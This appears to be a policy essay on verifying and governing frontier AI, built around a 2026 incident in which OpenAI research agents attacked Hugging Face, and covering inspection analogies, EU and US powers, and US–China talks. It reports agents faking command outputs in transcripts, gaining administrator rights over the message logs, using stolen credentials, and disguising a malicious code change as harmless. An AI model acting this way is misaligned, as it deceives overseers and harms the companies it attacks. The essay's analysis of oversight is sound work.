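Wijk and colleagues checked whether the records OpenAI gave them were complete. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. To test the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because some passages were missing.

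The IAEA used a similar check in South Africa, where inspectors compared the enrichment plant's logs with the government's stock of uranium. Those inspectors could measure the uranium themselves, whereas at OpenAI both the messages and the transcripts came from the company's computers. The investigators also had to take the company's word on several points, including that nobody had edited the transcripts and that its own researchers could not use the main model either. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been edited.

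The agents had falsified some of the records too. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had faked the output of a command. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out better disguised ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages for the investigation, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered much, but they can't be sure.

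Most engineering studies of verification address the risk of a dishonest operator. In this case, an honest operator might still hand over false records. An inspectorate would therefore want some measurements that the models could not alter, such as readings from a probe on the power cables or a separate record of the data leaving the building. These would not explain why an agent had attacked someone, but inspectors could compare them with the transcripts.

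Three people could not read all the evidence in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

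The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. That would pay three to five nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors for a year, at the salaries Andersson Sundén and colleagues give. OpenAI also had to switch off some of the model's safety filters before the model would do the work. An inspectorate would need its own budget for this kind of analysis and, preferably, a model from a company it was not investigating.

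The investigators took no fee, but they still depended on OpenAI because METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the problem. More money would not solve it, because a company can always decline to invite them again.

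In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter an air-crash site, demand records and publish its findings without the airline's approval. It can't ground an aircraft, which is a decision for the Federal Aviation Administration. An AI agreement could likewise separate inspection from the power to order a shutdown, so that inspectors who need candid answers from engineers could not themselves close the engineers' data centre. But the board's findings can still lead the Federal Aviation Administration to ground a fleet, so airlines have some reason to be guarded, and AI companies would too.

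### How Washington interrupted British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly does this, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the most advanced models come from American companies, and the institute sees them early only because the companies agree to share them.

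In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. NDTV Profit adds that the company gave them no explanation.

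Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. NDTV Profit describes a policy that required White House approval, while The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* calls it a request. If it was only a request, the institute's position was even weaker, because an informal message to two companies was enough to stop its work, and there was no formal order that anyone could challenge.

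The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would have access again. He had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

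The United States may have had a good reason to examine the models first, since an unreleased model that is good at hacking is worth stealing and each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. Even so, the decision was the US government's alone, and Britain's institute lost its access despite having money and skilled staff.

Britain is also a close American ally, with a minister who could raise the matter directly and a king who could host a summit. It got its access back within weeks. An international agency that relied on the same voluntary arrangements would have more trouble, particularly if its staff included Chinese citizens. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

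### What companies stopped

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, when the company cut the agents off from its systems. The transcripts support the company's date. Many of the agents had stopped running the day before, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

OpenAI says it later deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. This was a shutdown rather than a disposal, because someone with the key could still run the encrypted copy. The investigators could not check even the shutdown. They could report only that they were unable to use the model themselves, which would have been true even if OpenAI's staff still could.

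OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their other work during 2026. The companies themselves decided what to pause and when to resume, and the public mostly had to trust their announcements. A false announcement would have been risky, since hundreds of employees might have known it was false and any of them could have revealed it. But a competitor in China would have little reason to find that reassuring.

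A partial pause is harder for an outsider to confirm than a complete shutdown. A company that pauses one kind of training will probably use the chips for something else, so the building would look the same from outside and inspectors would have to verify how the chips are being used.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. This would address one weakness of the OpenAI investigation, which began more than two weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. An evaluator already at the company might have noticed this two months before the attack and asked the company what it planned to do.

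Resident evaluators would be a little like the American inspectors at Votkinsk, but a company could end a voluntary arrangement at any time, while the Soviet Union could not send the inspectors home without breaking a treaty. The evaluators would also work every day with the people they were supposed to judge. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in 2026 is voluntary too, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

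### What governments can order

Some governments do have legal power over AI companies. It mostly concerns who may use a finished model, and gives them much less control over training:

| | Can demand access to a model | Can keep a model from users | Can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model | Yes, in the EU | Not directly |
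| US government | Has controlled who else gets early access | Yes, it has blocked foreign users | Untested |

The European Commission is the closest thing to an international body that can order an AI company to withdraw a product. Its powers under the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. It can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

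The Commission acts for 27 countries, and none of them can veto its decision about a particular model. Its power comes from the size of the European market. An American company can escape it by not selling there, but that would be expensive. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which are presumed to carry systemic risk. This threshold is ten times the level at which the MIRI drafts would ban training.

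The Act would probably have been of limited use against the model behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI described it as a research model that it never intended to release, and the Act largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. The Commission might have been able to act through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. But the Commission could not have ordered OpenAI to stop an experiment in an American data centre. The Act also does not cover military or national security uses.

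The Commission is better protected from American pressure than the British institute because it can demand documents without Washington's goodwill, but it is not immune. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies, and a Commission decision to withdraw a leading American model could easily start a trade dispute. The Commission's powers are also too new to know how it would behave in such a dispute.

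The US state of Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. A legally required audit is harder to refuse than an investigation by invitation, but auditors who find a problem do not necessarily have the authority to stop the work. Trump's new federal AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times. This was a change for an administration that had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

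### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

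The Americans call this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the talks are not specifically about systems smarter than humans. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". The texts are otherwise almost identical.

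The next meeting was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would take the talks beyond exchanging views, but still far short of inspections.

The incident channel has also been slow to appear. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the agreement, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A secure channel is only an early step in MIRI's gradual route to a treaty.

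A channel between the US and China would be useful even without inspections. If American AI agents had attacked a company in Shenzhen, Beijing might have taken it for a US government operation, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. But Washington can only warn China about incidents it knows of, so it would depend on companies to notice what their agents were doing and report it promptly.

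Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not conduct major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

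The promise would be very difficult to verify. A foreign inspector would have to be present when officers chose their targets, which no army would allow. An officer could also approve each of a machine's recommendations within seconds, so a human would be involved in every decision but not really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

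The US and Chinese governments were still arguing over chips while their presidents discussed cooperation. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese organisations could previously rent in other countries. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule could also make it harder to avoid inspection by renting chips abroad. But the United States imposed it to stay ahead of China, so Beijing is unlikely to see it as a step towards shared controls.

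Export controls may also be losing their effect. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States can still put pressure on China by withholding chips, but not indefinitely.

### The argument over a new body

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, a more modest plan than the international AI agency some political leaders have called for. He intends to make it the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to LBC. Since the autumn of 2026, he has also known that Washington can interrupt the British testing that part of that role depends on.

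The strongest opponent is the US government. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Soon afterwards, he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He may mean that he will accept rules he negotiates with Xi but not rules from an organisation where other countries vote. The November MIRI draft gives the two countries all the power, so it would suit that preference better than the September draft, but its ban on large training runs would probably destroy more value than he would accept.

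Bessent argues against slowing down because, he says, AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His argument has some force if Chinese developers would continue anyway, because a country that stopped alone would have weaker defences. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American laboratory at the frontier. Staying ahead of China does not protect against that kind of accident, and may make it more likely if companies hurry.

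Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, objects for a different reason. He told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that regulating AI research was counterproductive and that it was premature to debate existential risk when no machine could learn as well as a cat. He also suspected large companies of using safety to keep out smaller rivals. The Hugging Face attack weakens the case for waiting, because the agents caused damage though they were far from superintelligent. It doesn't refute him on extinction, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not take over anything.

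LeCun's worry about large companies is harder to dismiss. If an inspectorate required every developer to host resident evaluators and keep detailed records, OpenAI could afford to comply more easily than a university could. The MIRI drafts exempt small clusters, but the exemption would protect fewer developers as the limits fell.

Some members of the US Congress want to go much further than creating an agency. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Her position is far from the president's, and a treaty would need support from both the White House and the Senate. A treaty could also take effect under one administration and lose its funding or its American inspectors under the next.

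China speaks more warmly of international cooperation. Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. He also encourages countries to use open-source AI, and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. This would give poorer countries models they can run without permission from Washington or a large company, but it would also put more models beyond an inspectorate's reach.
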